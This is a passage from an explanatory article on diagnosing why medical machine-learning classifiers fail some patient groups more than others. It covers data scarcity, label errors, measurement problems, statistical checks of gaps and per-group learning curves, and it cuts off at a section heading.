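# Diagnosing whether a model's subgroup failures come from too little data, wrong labels or poor measurement

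## What can make a model fail one group more than another?

A machine-learning classifier sorts cases into categories, such as ill and healthy, using a rule fitted to past examples. It can be right about most people and still be wrong much more often about one group than another. This difference is called a performance gap. A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, found that several systems perform differently across racial and ethnic groups. The size of a gap does not reveal its cause. The model may have had too few examples of the group it fails, the recorded answers for that group may be wrong, or an instrument may measure its members less accurately. A fix for one of these problems can be useless for another.

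Developers build a classifier from a training set, a collection of past cases. Each case has features, the facts the model uses to make a prediction (such as the pixels of an X-ray, a blood pressure or a postcode), and a label, the recorded answer. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as the method allows. The developers then count its mistakes on a test set, which the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, describes as data not used to train the algorithm. A prediction counts as a mistake if it differs from the test case's label. Ideally, test labels come from a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth, such as a biopsy, but they often come from a cheaper source.

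An average over the whole test set hides how a model performs on small groups. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, therefore describe disaggregated evaluation, which means assessing a system and reporting its performance separately for each group. The result depends partly on which groups are compared. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an automatic search for subgroups in the results of a classifier for enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the groups it found, a wider spread than across the usual recorded categories, though part of the spread may come from differences in how common the condition was. Few manufacturers publish any breakdown by group. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023, only 60 had a reported bias assessment, according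 to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. For AI radiology software approved in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product that reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

In an invented example, a hospital trains a classifier to detect a lung disease from chest scans. The training set contains 10,000 patients from group A and 400 from group B. On the test set, the model errs on 12% of group A and 20% of group B. If the test set has the same proportions of each group as the training set, the overall error rate is 12.3%, and someone who looks only at that figure won't notice a problem.

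### Three suspects

Most people first suspect group B's small sample of 400 patients. A rule fitted to so few patients depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the records, which makes it less accurate on new patients. Training also usually minimises the average error over all examples. Group B supplies fewer than 4% of them, so a rule that fits A well and B poorly can still have a low average error. But Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that a small share of the training data need not hurt a group if the same rule is best for everyone. In that case the 10,000 patients from A supply most of what the model needs for B.

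Wrong labels can be in the training set, the test set or both. Wrong test labels alone can make a model look worse on one group. Suppose a model errs on 12% of patients in both group A and group B, but one B patient in ten, at random, has a wrong test label. The evaluator then counts nine-tenths of the real errors (10.8% of the group) plus one-tenth of the correct answers (8.8%), and reports an error rate of 19.6% for B.

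Wrong labels in the training set can lead a model to learn a wrong rule, but the harm depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, Jones and Glocker (2025) used eleven pairings of a medical image collection with a trait such as sex or age. In each, they relabelled a random quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy, trained disease classifiers and tested them on clean labels. They also measured subgroup separability, here the score of a second classifier that guesses the patient's group from the image (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Where that score was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above it, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has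 to apply one rule to both, and the large majority of labels were correct, which kept that rule roughly right.

If the same systematic mistake affects both the training and test sets, testing won't reveal it. If clinicians tend to overlook the disease in group B, the model learns to overlook it too, and each missed case counts as a correct answer in the test. The true gap could then be larger than eight points. Proxy labels, which record a substitute for the quantity that matters, cause a similar problem. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial program whose developers used past health-care costs as a measure of patients' needs, although racial groups differ in their access to care.

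Poor measurement acts earlier, when an instrument records the features. Abdominal ultrasound gives worse images of obese patients, and pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) includes the oximeter case in its survey of clinical disparities. If a scanner blurs the images of group B, an ill patient and a healthy one may produce the same image, and no model can tell them apart from that image alone. The problem continues after training, because the hospital will use the same scanner on its next patient from group B.

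### Two rival explanations

Even when an evaluator has ruled out too little data, wrong labels and poor measurement, a model may fail one group more often because the task is harder in that group. Suppose the best possible model errs on 4% of patients with clear-cut signs and 36% of borderline patients in both groups. If a quarter of group A and half of group B are borderline, its error rates are 12% and 20%. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a model that does as well as possible for every group will not usually do equally well for all of them, because the mix of cases differs. Petersen and colleagues add that the task can also be harder in one group when the data leave out causes of illness. For example, hormone levels fluctuate more in women and matter for many diagnoses,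 so a model without hormone measurements faces a harder problem in women.

Poor measurement can be a plausible explanation for a subgroup gap and still be hard to establish. In a 2020 study by Larrazabal and colleagues, chest X-ray classifiers trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse). Other researchers suggested that breast tissue obscures the lungs. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias...?*, tested this idea by cropping the lower two-fifths off every image. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. Cropping is a crude test, since it also removes part of the lungs. Their comparison of two public image collections is more persuasive. For pneumothorax, the classifiers did better on men in the NIH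 collection and better on women in CheXpert, and a large gap appeared only when the researchers tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. If anatomy caused the gap, it should favor the same sex in both collections.

Weng and colleagues concluded that something in the datasets causes the gaps, but could not identify it. They found signs of label errors in both collections, and more in NIH. Chest drains, the tubes that treat a pneumothorax, are another possible cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifiers did worse on pneumothorax patients without a drain than on those with one, so a difference in how many men and women have drains could alone produce a gap between the sexes.

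The other rival explanation is that the model is too simple to fit both groups. Suppose the disease shows as a density reading above 60 in group A and above 50 in group B. A model with a single cut-off will put it near 60, because A supplies 96% of the examples, and will miss the ill members of B with readings between 50 and 60. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term aggregation bias for cases like this, where one model serves groups that would each do better with their own.

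Published accounts of performance gaps often cover only some of these five causes. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) attributes unequal performance to sparse data, skewed datasets and modelling decisions, and mentions neither labels nor sensors. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) covers small samples, inflexible models and missing variables, and explicitly sets biased labels aside. An evaluator who works from a list that omits labels will tend to blame other causes for failures that come from label problems.

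### What a model could achieve in each group

Petersen and colleagues divide the possible explanations into two kinds. Either the model performs below the achievable level for a group, or that level is itself lower for that group than for others. They define the achievable level as the performance one would get for the group with unlimited training examples and ideal modelling choices. The error that would remain at that level is irreducible, and any error beyond it is reducible.

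Irreducible error is error that no model can avoid with the features at hand. Suppose 100 patients from group B have indistinguishable scans, and 80 of them are ill and 20 healthy. The model has to give all 100 the same answer, and the best one, "ill", is wrong for 20 of them. More scans of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 80–20 split but would not prevent any of these mistakes. A blood test that identified the 20 healthy patients would prevent all of them.

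Group B's 20% error rate could therefore consist of 12 points that no model could avoid and 8 that better training would remove, or of 20 unavoidable points. Too few examples and too simple a model add reducible error, while poor measurement and a harder task add irreducible error. Petersen and colleagues stress that a group's share of the training data can never affect the irreducible part. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) makes a similar distinction between epistemic (reducible) and aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a sound learning method removes all the epistemic uncertainty and leaves the aleatoric. In practice nobody has the ideal model, so researchers often cannot estimate irreducible error directly, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes. They have to infer it from other signs, such as how the error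 falls as the training set grows.

Labels fit this scheme awkwardly because Petersen and colleagues define irreducible error against the true answers, which an evaluator rarely has. When the evaluator uses recorded labels instead, random mistakes in the test set keep the measured error rate above zero, just as a hard task would. In the earlier calculation, the model was right about 88% of group B, and no improvement in its training could have brought the measured error near zero. For diagnosis, it is more practical to define irreducible error against the given features and the recorded labels, including the labels' mistakes, because that is all a test can detect.

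Poor measurement and a harder task are also difficult to tell apart, because both raise the lowest error a model can reach. The distinction depends on what else could be measured. If a better scanner lowers group B's error, the problem was poor measurement by the old scanner. If no available instrument lowers it, the task is harder for group B, at least for now.

### What the wrong remedy costs

If the hospital spends its budget on data from 9,600 more group B patients, recorded and labelled as before, so that the groups are equal in size, the result depends on what caused the model's failures. The remedies in the last column largely follow Petersen and colleagues.

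| Cause of the gap | Effect of 9,600 more examples from B | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | B's error falls towards 12% | More examples from B, or a more constrained model until they arrive |
| Systematically wrong training labels | The model learns the mistake more firmly | Labels from a better reference standard, or a different target in place of a bad proxy |
| Wrong labels in the test set only | The measured gap stays | Relabelling the test set |
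| Poor measurement | B's error stalls at its floor | A better sensor or additional features |
| Harder task | B's error stalls at its floor | New kinds of measurement, or a different prediction task |
| Model too simple | The compromise shifts towards B and A's error rises | A more flexible model, or one model per group |

In four of the six rows, the hospital has paid for thousands of scans without helping the patients of group B. Better data can help where more data of the same kind would not. Petersen and colleagues describe work on skin disease in which Daneshjou and colleagues strongly reduced the performance gap between skin colours by further training on images with biopsy-proven labels.

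The opposite mistake is to conclude that the task is harder for group B and investigate no further. If the real cause was too few examples, group B will keep getting wrong answers 20% of the time when more data could have reduced that to 12%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), which investigates when a group's share of the training data affects its results, warns that such findings could become an excuse for not investing in data on marginalised groups. Training a separate model for each group is also risky. If the cause was too few examples, group B's model will have learned from only 400 patients.

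A third course is to skip the diagnosis and force the error rates to be equal. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) shows that even replacing enough of a model's predictions with coin tosses would do this. In the hospital's case, tossing a coin for 21% of group A would raise A's error to 20%, equal to B's, without helping any patient in B. Researchers call this levelling down. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that outline structures in images, reports that when the labels were biased, fairness methods that suppress group information did no better than ordinary training and could also level performance down.

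Petersen and colleagues advise checking whether the gap is real before looking for a remedy. Their tests for the other causes all rely on correct labels, so undetected label errors can make every later step of the diagnosis unreliable.

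## Is the gap real, or does the test produce it?

An evaluator can check whether a gap is real without retraining the model, using only its predictions, the test labels and a few recorded facts about each patient. The gap may come from chance, wrong test labels or the chosen measure. It may also reflect a difference in some trait other than the one that defines the groups.

### Chance

Suppose the hospital's test set contains 100 ill patients from group B, and the classifier flags 80 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 80%, and its false negative rate is 20%. A different 100 patients would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much the figure typically varies between samples. For a share p among n patients it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 8 points, to each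 side, so the true sensitivity for group B could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

Suppose the classifier also flags 850 of 1,000 ill patients from group A, a sensitivity of 85%. A's standard error is only 1.1 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 1.1²), or 4.2 points. The interval for the 5-point gap runs from −3 to 13 points, so the data are consistent with no gap or with one of 12 points. Testing more patients from A would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from B.

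If B had 306 ill patients and the same 5-point gap appeared, the interval would just exclude zero. But 306 is too few to plan for, because a true 5-point gap will measure smaller than 5 points, and so go undetected, in about half of all tests. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors wide, which takes about 840 ill patients from B alongside A's 1,000. If one in ten B patients has the disease, the hospital would need to test 8,400 people from B, 21 times as many as it had for training. With only 100 ill patients from B, the true gap would have to be about 13 points for the same chance of detection.

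Roy and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulated audit of 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as insurance and income. The size of a characteristic's gap predicted only loosely how often the gap reached statistical significance (a rank correlation of 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect for that characteristic raised the correlation to 0.78. Whether a gap is significant therefore depends partly on how many ill members the group has.

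A test sample of several hundred patients can include very few from small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a kidney injury dataset from which a random sample of 511 patients would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, most of them probably without the condition. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other". *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) proposes a regression instead of a separate calculation for each group, and reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 people. The estimate for a tiny group then depends on the assumption that the group resembles the others in ways the regression can describe, which an evaluator who suspects a problem specific to that group may not accept.

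Chance produces larger gaps between the best and worst groups when there are many groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. Each group of 50 has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the best group will typically beat the worst by some 28 points even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. They showed that common summaries, such as the difference between the highest and lowest score, overstate disparities. On average, the measured variance between groups equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so an evaluator can correct the measured variance by subtracting that mean.

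Ordinary bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the test data many times, do not solve the problem because resampling adds more noise. In the simulation with equal groups, these intervals missed the true variance of zero in all 1,000 runs, even after the simple subtraction. Intervals that also correct for the resampling noise included zero in 99.7% of runs. Lum and colleagues applied both methods to a classifier that predicts high incomes from 1994 census records. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in sensitivity by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

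Testing each group separately also risks false alarms. An evaluator who tests 20 groups at the 5% level will get one on average even if no gap exists. The software toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) corrects for the number of tests and limits that number by comparing each group only with people who differ from it on every defining trait. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over.

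### Wrong test labels

A larger test set reduces the differences between groups that arise by chance, but not the false gap that wrong test labels can create, as in the previous section's example. Suppose the model is 90% accurate for both groups, and the labels are wrong at random for 2% of group A and 10% of group B. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4% for A and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% for B, a gap of 6.4 points.

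In general, a model with true accuracy a, tested on labels with an error rate e, has a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1). Label errors therefore lower the measured accuracy of good models more than that of poor ones. An evaluator who knows e can calculate the true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e), which for B gives (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 90%. Rechecking a random sample of B's labels against a reference standard would give an estimate of e.

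Label errors distort measured sensitivity more than measured accuracy. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with 80% sensitivity that also correctly clears 80% of healthy people, and tested it on labels with various error rates. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the labels have a 10% error rate, they mark 90 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones as ill. The model flags 72 of those ill patients and 18 of those healthy ones, so its measured sensitivity is 90 out of 180, or 50%. If 300 of the 1,000 were ill, it would be 68%. Two groups with the same true sensitivity and the same rate of label error can thus show an 18-point gap only because the disease is more common in one of them.

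Test label errors can also distort results more for the smaller group, even when they are equally common in every group. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept each model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. They measured calibration error, which is how far predicted probabilities stray from observed frequencies. In all six tasks, it changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Real label errors are seldom this random. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found that systematically flawed test labels gave a misleading measure of a breast MRI model's performance gap between age groups.

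Labels can also hide a gap when the model and the labels are wrong about the same patients. Measured accuracy is 1 − m − e + 2s, where m is the model's error rate, e is the labels' error rate, and s is the share of patients on whom both are wrong. Suppose the model is 90% accurate for group A, whose labels are perfect, and 80% accurate for group B, whose labels are wrong 10% of the time. If B's label errors are independent of the model's, s is 0.02 and B's measured accuracy is 74%, which exaggerates the gap. If half of B's label errors fall on patients the model also gets wrong, its measured accuracy is 80%, the true figure. If all of them do, it is 90%, the same as A's, and the measured gap is zero.

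*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a similar calculation for a blood test. The test has a true sensitivity of 80%, and the reference it is compared against finds only half of ill patients. The measured sensitivity is still 80% if the two tests' errors are unrelated, but it rises to 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients.

A labeller and a model are likely to make the same errors when they look at the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, accepts labels made from the same X-ray if the claim is only that the model finds what experts see on it, but not as evidence that the model detects the disease. A scanner that blurs one group's images misleads the expert and the model together, so the group with the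 worst images may appear to have the best test results. Only a reference from another source, such as a biopsy, would reveal this.

### The choice of measure

Even with perfect labels and plenty of patients, some measures differ between groups when the model performs equally well at detecting illness and clearing healthy patients in both. Suppose it finds 80% of ill patients and clears 95% of healthy ones in each group, and that 5% of group A and 30% of group B are ill. The model then looks worse for B on accuracy (91%, against 94% for A) but worse for A on precision, the share of flagged patients who are really ill (46%, against 87% for B).

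Sutariya and Petersen found this effect in a skin cancer classifier. Its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but the differences mostly followed how common cancer was in each. They found no significant difference in AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the disease is or on the cut-off for flagging a patient.

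For the same reason, AUROC can miss a gap that matters to patients. Sutariya and Petersen also trained a chest X-ray model whose labels include "No finding". The rate at which it wrongly gave ill patients this label, implying that they were healthy, differed significantly between racial groups, although AUROC did not. The ROC curves were similar for Black and white patients, but the shared cut-off fell at different points on them. In such cases, the remedy may be a different cut-off rather than new data. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, setting a cut-off for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. However, the X-ray test set had only about 35 patients per racial group whose correct label was "No finding", so the lack of a significant AUROC difference is weak evidence that none exists.

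The size and direction of a subgroup gap can depend on the measure. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports a classifier for enlarged hearts whose accuracy was 83% for Black patients and 87% overall. But it detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, and its AUROC was 0.86 for both. The classifier flagged Black patients more readily, so it missed a smaller share of their enlarged hearts but raised more false alarms. Whether it failed Black patients depends on which error does more harm.

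Sensitivity and AUROC still depend on case mix, meaning how many patients are hard to diagnose. Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to separate this effect from others. The evaluator picks a control variable, such as the patients' features, and uses it to estimate the probability that each test patient belongs to group B. The evaluator then averages the model's results over the whole test set, weighting each patient by this probability so that the set has B's mix of cases, and compares this average with B's actual result.

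In the previous section's example, the model errs on 4% of clear-cut patients and 36% of borderline patients, and half of group B is borderline. Weighting the whole test set to be half borderline gives an error rate of 20%. Group B's error rate is also 20%, so case mix explains the entire gap. If B's error rate were 26%, six percentage points of the gap would need another explanation.

The right control variable depends on how the groups differ, and Pfohl and colleagues worked out which one suffices in each case.

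| How the groups differ | Control that explains the gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| B has more borderline patients, but the same features imply the same risk | The features | The model ignores group membership, or is the best possible for each group |
| The disease is commoner in B, but ill patients look alike in both groups | The true outcome | The model ignores group membership |
| The same features imply different risks in A and B | The model's risk score | The model is the best possible for each group |

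The evaluations generally behaved as predicted on simulated data. On Californian census records, differences in people's recorded features explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted who earns more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who has public health insurance. Giving the model each person's group as an input also improved its insurance predictions for nearly every group.

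If a model ignores group membership and a gap remains after controlling for the features, the same recorded features go with different outcomes in the two groups. Wrong labels, a sensor that reads differently in one group, or a cause of illness missing from the data could each produce this difference, so the remaining gap is a reason to check for them.

Finding no remainder is less informative than finding one. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a very poor model can pass the test as easily as the best possible one. In the example, the test shows that B does worse because it has more borderline patients, but not whether 36% is the lowest achievable error for such patients or the result of too few training examples. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that the test data represent the people who will use the system. If a patient's chance of being included in the data depends on both outcome and group,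 even an excellent model of those data can mislead.

### A gap under the wrong name

Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of patients at one hospital and 22% at another, whatever their group. If a sixth of group A and five-sixths of group B attend the second hospital, the error rates are 12% for A and 20% for B, even though there is no gap within either hospital. Group B patients still get more wrong answers, so the harm is real, but the place to look for its cause is the second hospital, perhaps its scanner. Similarly, a gap by recorded race may be a gap by skin tone or by the device a clinic owns.

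This happened with the chest X-ray gap between men and women that Weng and colleagues could not explain by anatomy. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up by Olesen and colleagues. Chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and the model used these objects as signs of disease. When the researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

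Alloula and colleagues then tested what happens when developers try to repair a gap using the wrong groups. They built image and text datasets in which a misleading cue matched the correct answer for 95% of one group and 80% of the other, and applied four standard repair methods with up to 15 groupings of the data. Some groupings gave a large improvement, while others left the model worse than no repair. They concluded that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups in the repair.

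Sometimes nobody recorded the trait that matters. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tried to find groups defined by such traits automatically. They used CLIP, a general image model, to produce a numerical description of each image and combined this with the classifier's prediction. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups without using labels or patient records.

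In their first experiment, they created performance gaps with known causes by adding two artifacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. They made both more common in images of ill patients so that the classifier would learn to rely on them. An evaluator who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger gaps that the tag caused. The clustering found those gaps without information about either artifact.

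They then ran the method on unaltered images. In more than 22,000 test X-rays, it found groups in which the heart classifier was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% for most groups. These groups matched sex, age and ethnicity poorly. Among skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant cases with an accuracy of 5%.

These gaps may be exaggerated, because the model's predictions helped to define the groups. A cluster of patients whom the model has flagged will show high sensitivity and many false alarms, whatever trait its members share. An accuracy of 5% in the skin lesion group means that the model called nearly every benign lesion malignant. In the 2026 extension of the study, the worst of the 15 groups had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) of 2%. Because the model flagged almost everyone in that group, its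 accuracy of 61% is close to the share of the group who are ill. The group's AUROC was also low, at 0.67, but picking patients with similar scores tends to lower AUROC too.

The extension's attempt to describe the groups is more useful. The type of X-ray view had the strongest links to group membership. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and only one group had a significant link to any ethnicity. Some groups matched none of the recorded attributes. The second-worst group contained many patients with pacemakers, so the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. They had only 200 such images to test on, so a gain of that size could be luck.

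## What does a learning curve for each group show?

If a gap survives these checks, an evaluator who can retrain the model can test more directly whether too few examples caused it. The evaluator trains the model on increasing amounts of the data and measures the error on new patients each time. A learning curve plots this error against the number of training examples. If the curve is still falling at the current size, more data will probably help, but if it is flat, something else probably limits the model. Chen and colleagues' method for comparing groups uses this idea and starts by splitting each group's error into noise, bias and variance.

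### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues call irreducible error "noise". In the earlier example of 100 patients with indistinguishable scans, 80 of whom are ill, the noise is 0.2.

Bias and variance describe the error that training adds. If the hospital collected many training sets of the same size from the same population and trained a model on each, the main prediction for a patient would be the answer that most of the models gave. Bias, which here does not mean prejudice, is the error of the main prediction measured against the best possible answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. Variance is the share of models that disagree with the main prediction.

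Suppose 90% of the models answer "ill" for the 100 patients. The bias is 0 and the variance is 0.1. Models that answer "ill" are wrong about 20% of the patients and the others are wrong about 80%, so the average error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. This is less than the sum of the noise and the variance, which is 30%, because a model that doesn't give the best answer is right about the 20 healthy patients. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the noise by 2p − 1, where p is the share of models that give the best answer, and get 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 26%.

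If only 30% of the models answered "ill", the bias would be 1. The variance of 0.3 would then lower the error, because the models in the minority give the best answer, and the error would be −0.4 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 62%. When a model predicts a number and the evaluator uses the squared error, the three parts add up to the error.

Averaging over all the patients in a group gives that group's noise N, bias B and variance V, each including these adjustments. The performance gap is then

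gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

Each difference has its own remedy. More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new variables reduce noise.

Variance can differ between groups of equal size. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share one model, the same estimation error can increase prediction error more for one group than for the other, because their features have different distributions. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with finite data and no further assumptions, no training method can reliably avoid unequal performance, even when a perfect rule for everyone exists. Too few examples can therefore create a gap between groups even when the task has no noise.

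Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only if it has additional information or more bias or variance than the best possible model. The gap in error is zero only if differences in bias and variance exactly offset the difference in noise, and the best possible model has no bias or variance. If the noise were 10% for group A and 18% for group B, a developer with no new variables could equalise the error rates only if A's were at least 18%, eight points above the lowest possible.

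Variance is the easiest of the three parts to measure. The evaluator retrains the model on resampled data and counts how often its answers change. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that noise and bias are harder to measure directly. Learning curves offer an indirect way to measure them, because variance shrinks as the training set grows and noise does not.

### Fitting the curves

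Chen and colleagues assume that once the training set is large enough, each group's error follows an inverse power law:

error = a·n^(−b) + d

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the error floor. The constant a sets the size of the error above the floor, and b sets how fast that error shrinks as n grows. Earlier studies found such curves for neural networks and several other kinds of classifier.

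*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers a reason for the shape. If a task consisted of K equally common situations, the share not yet mastered would fall exponentially, as e^(−n/K). If a few situations are common and many are rare, new ones keep turning up and the curve follows a power law. For one class of problems, the paper derives an exponent b of 1/2. Doubling the data then removes 29% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes four times as much data.

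The procedure has five steps:

1. Hold out at least 20% of the data for testing.
2. Train the model on random subsets of the rest, at several sizes.
3. Repeat with new random splits and average the errors at each size. Chen and colleagues used 50 trials.
4. Fit a, b and d separately for each group.
5. Extend each group's curve to the size of interest and subtract one from the other.

Any step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing values, should use only the training subset. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) point out in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves, that an evaluator who wants to know how much data is needed cannot assume access to the rest of the data.

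In the running example, the classifier misclassifies 20% of patients in group B after training on 400 patients from that group. Many learning curves pass through that point, and two of them lead to opposite decisions. For simplicity, n counts only examples from B. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* describes a fuller law that also counts the rest of the training data.

| Training examples from B | Error = 0.10 + 2n^(−1/2) | Error = 0.18 + 0.4n^(−1/2) |
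|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 22% |
| 400 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 18.4% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 18% |

The hospital can look for the difference without recruiting new patients by retraining on 100 of its 400. If the error rises to 30%, the curve is steep, and quadrupling the data from 400 to 1,600 patients should remove another five percentage points. If it rises only to 22%, the same increase in data should remove one point. The hospital can use the slope to judge whether the next batch of data is worth its cost, and the floor to judge whether any amount of data would be enough.

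The comparison with group A matters as much as B's own curve. Suppose A's error also follows 0.10 + 2n^(−1/2), so its error with 10,000 patients is 12%. If B follows the same curve, the eight-point gap comes entirely from B having fewer examples and would vanish if both groups had the same number. If B follows the flatter curve, an eight-point gap would remain even with unlimited data from both groups.

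In the second case the two curves cross at 400 patients from each group, where the model would be equally good for both. With 100 from each group it would be worse for A, and with 10,000 it would be worse for B. Chen and colleagues show that two power-law curves can cross at most twice. An evaluator who finds no gap at one training size therefore can't assume there will be none at another.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

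Chen and colleagues first used 32,561 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their model, a random forest, combined the votes of many decision trees and did not receive a person's sex as an input. Trained on 80% of the records, it missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women.

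Raising the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. The model trained on 80% of the records had gaps of 0.06 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited data left gaps of about 0.04 and 0.08. By this estimate, more records of the same kind would close about a third of the false-negative gap and none of the false-positive gap. The gaps measured at 80% are rough, since the 95% interval for women's false negatives extends more than six points to each side.

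The second experiment predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients and highest for patients recorded as "other". Group size does not explain this order, because the data included 832 Hispanic, 3,761 "other" and 18,377 white patients. Death rates do not fully explain it either, because the error differed greatly between Hispanic and Black patients even though similar shares of them died (about 10% and 11%). As the training set grew, the error fell in every group, some of the gaps narrowed, and the curves seemed to level off.

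Chen and colleagues sorted the notes automatically by topic and found larger gaps within particular illnesses. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for "other" patients. A learning curve for these patients suggested that more of the same data would not reduce the error. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more features for them instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history.

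In the third experiment, a model predicted the ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for these and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The fitted learning curves would level off at nearly equal errors, 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues concluded that more reviews of women's books might remove the gap completely.

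These floors are hard to believe. A mean squared error of 0.0013 would mean the model's predictions were typically off by less than 0.04 of a point on a five-point scale, although people who write similar reviews can easily give different ratings. A second test supports the conclusion better. Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below that for men's. This test used linear regression instead of a random forest, but it measured the effect of more data without extrapolating.

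In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) also added real data to test whether a gap could be corrected. Their model predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Its AUROC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 for patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. They added patients from this group using other hospitals' records, kept the rest of the training data fixed, and averaged the results over ten random samples at each size.

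With 2,000 such patients, the group's AUROC became comparable to that of many other poorly served groups in the study, which scored between 0.82 and 0.93. Subbaswamy and colleagues judged the gap largely fixable. The curve is good evidence that too few examples caused part of the problem, but that range is still well below 0.986.

### Why the floor is hard to estimate

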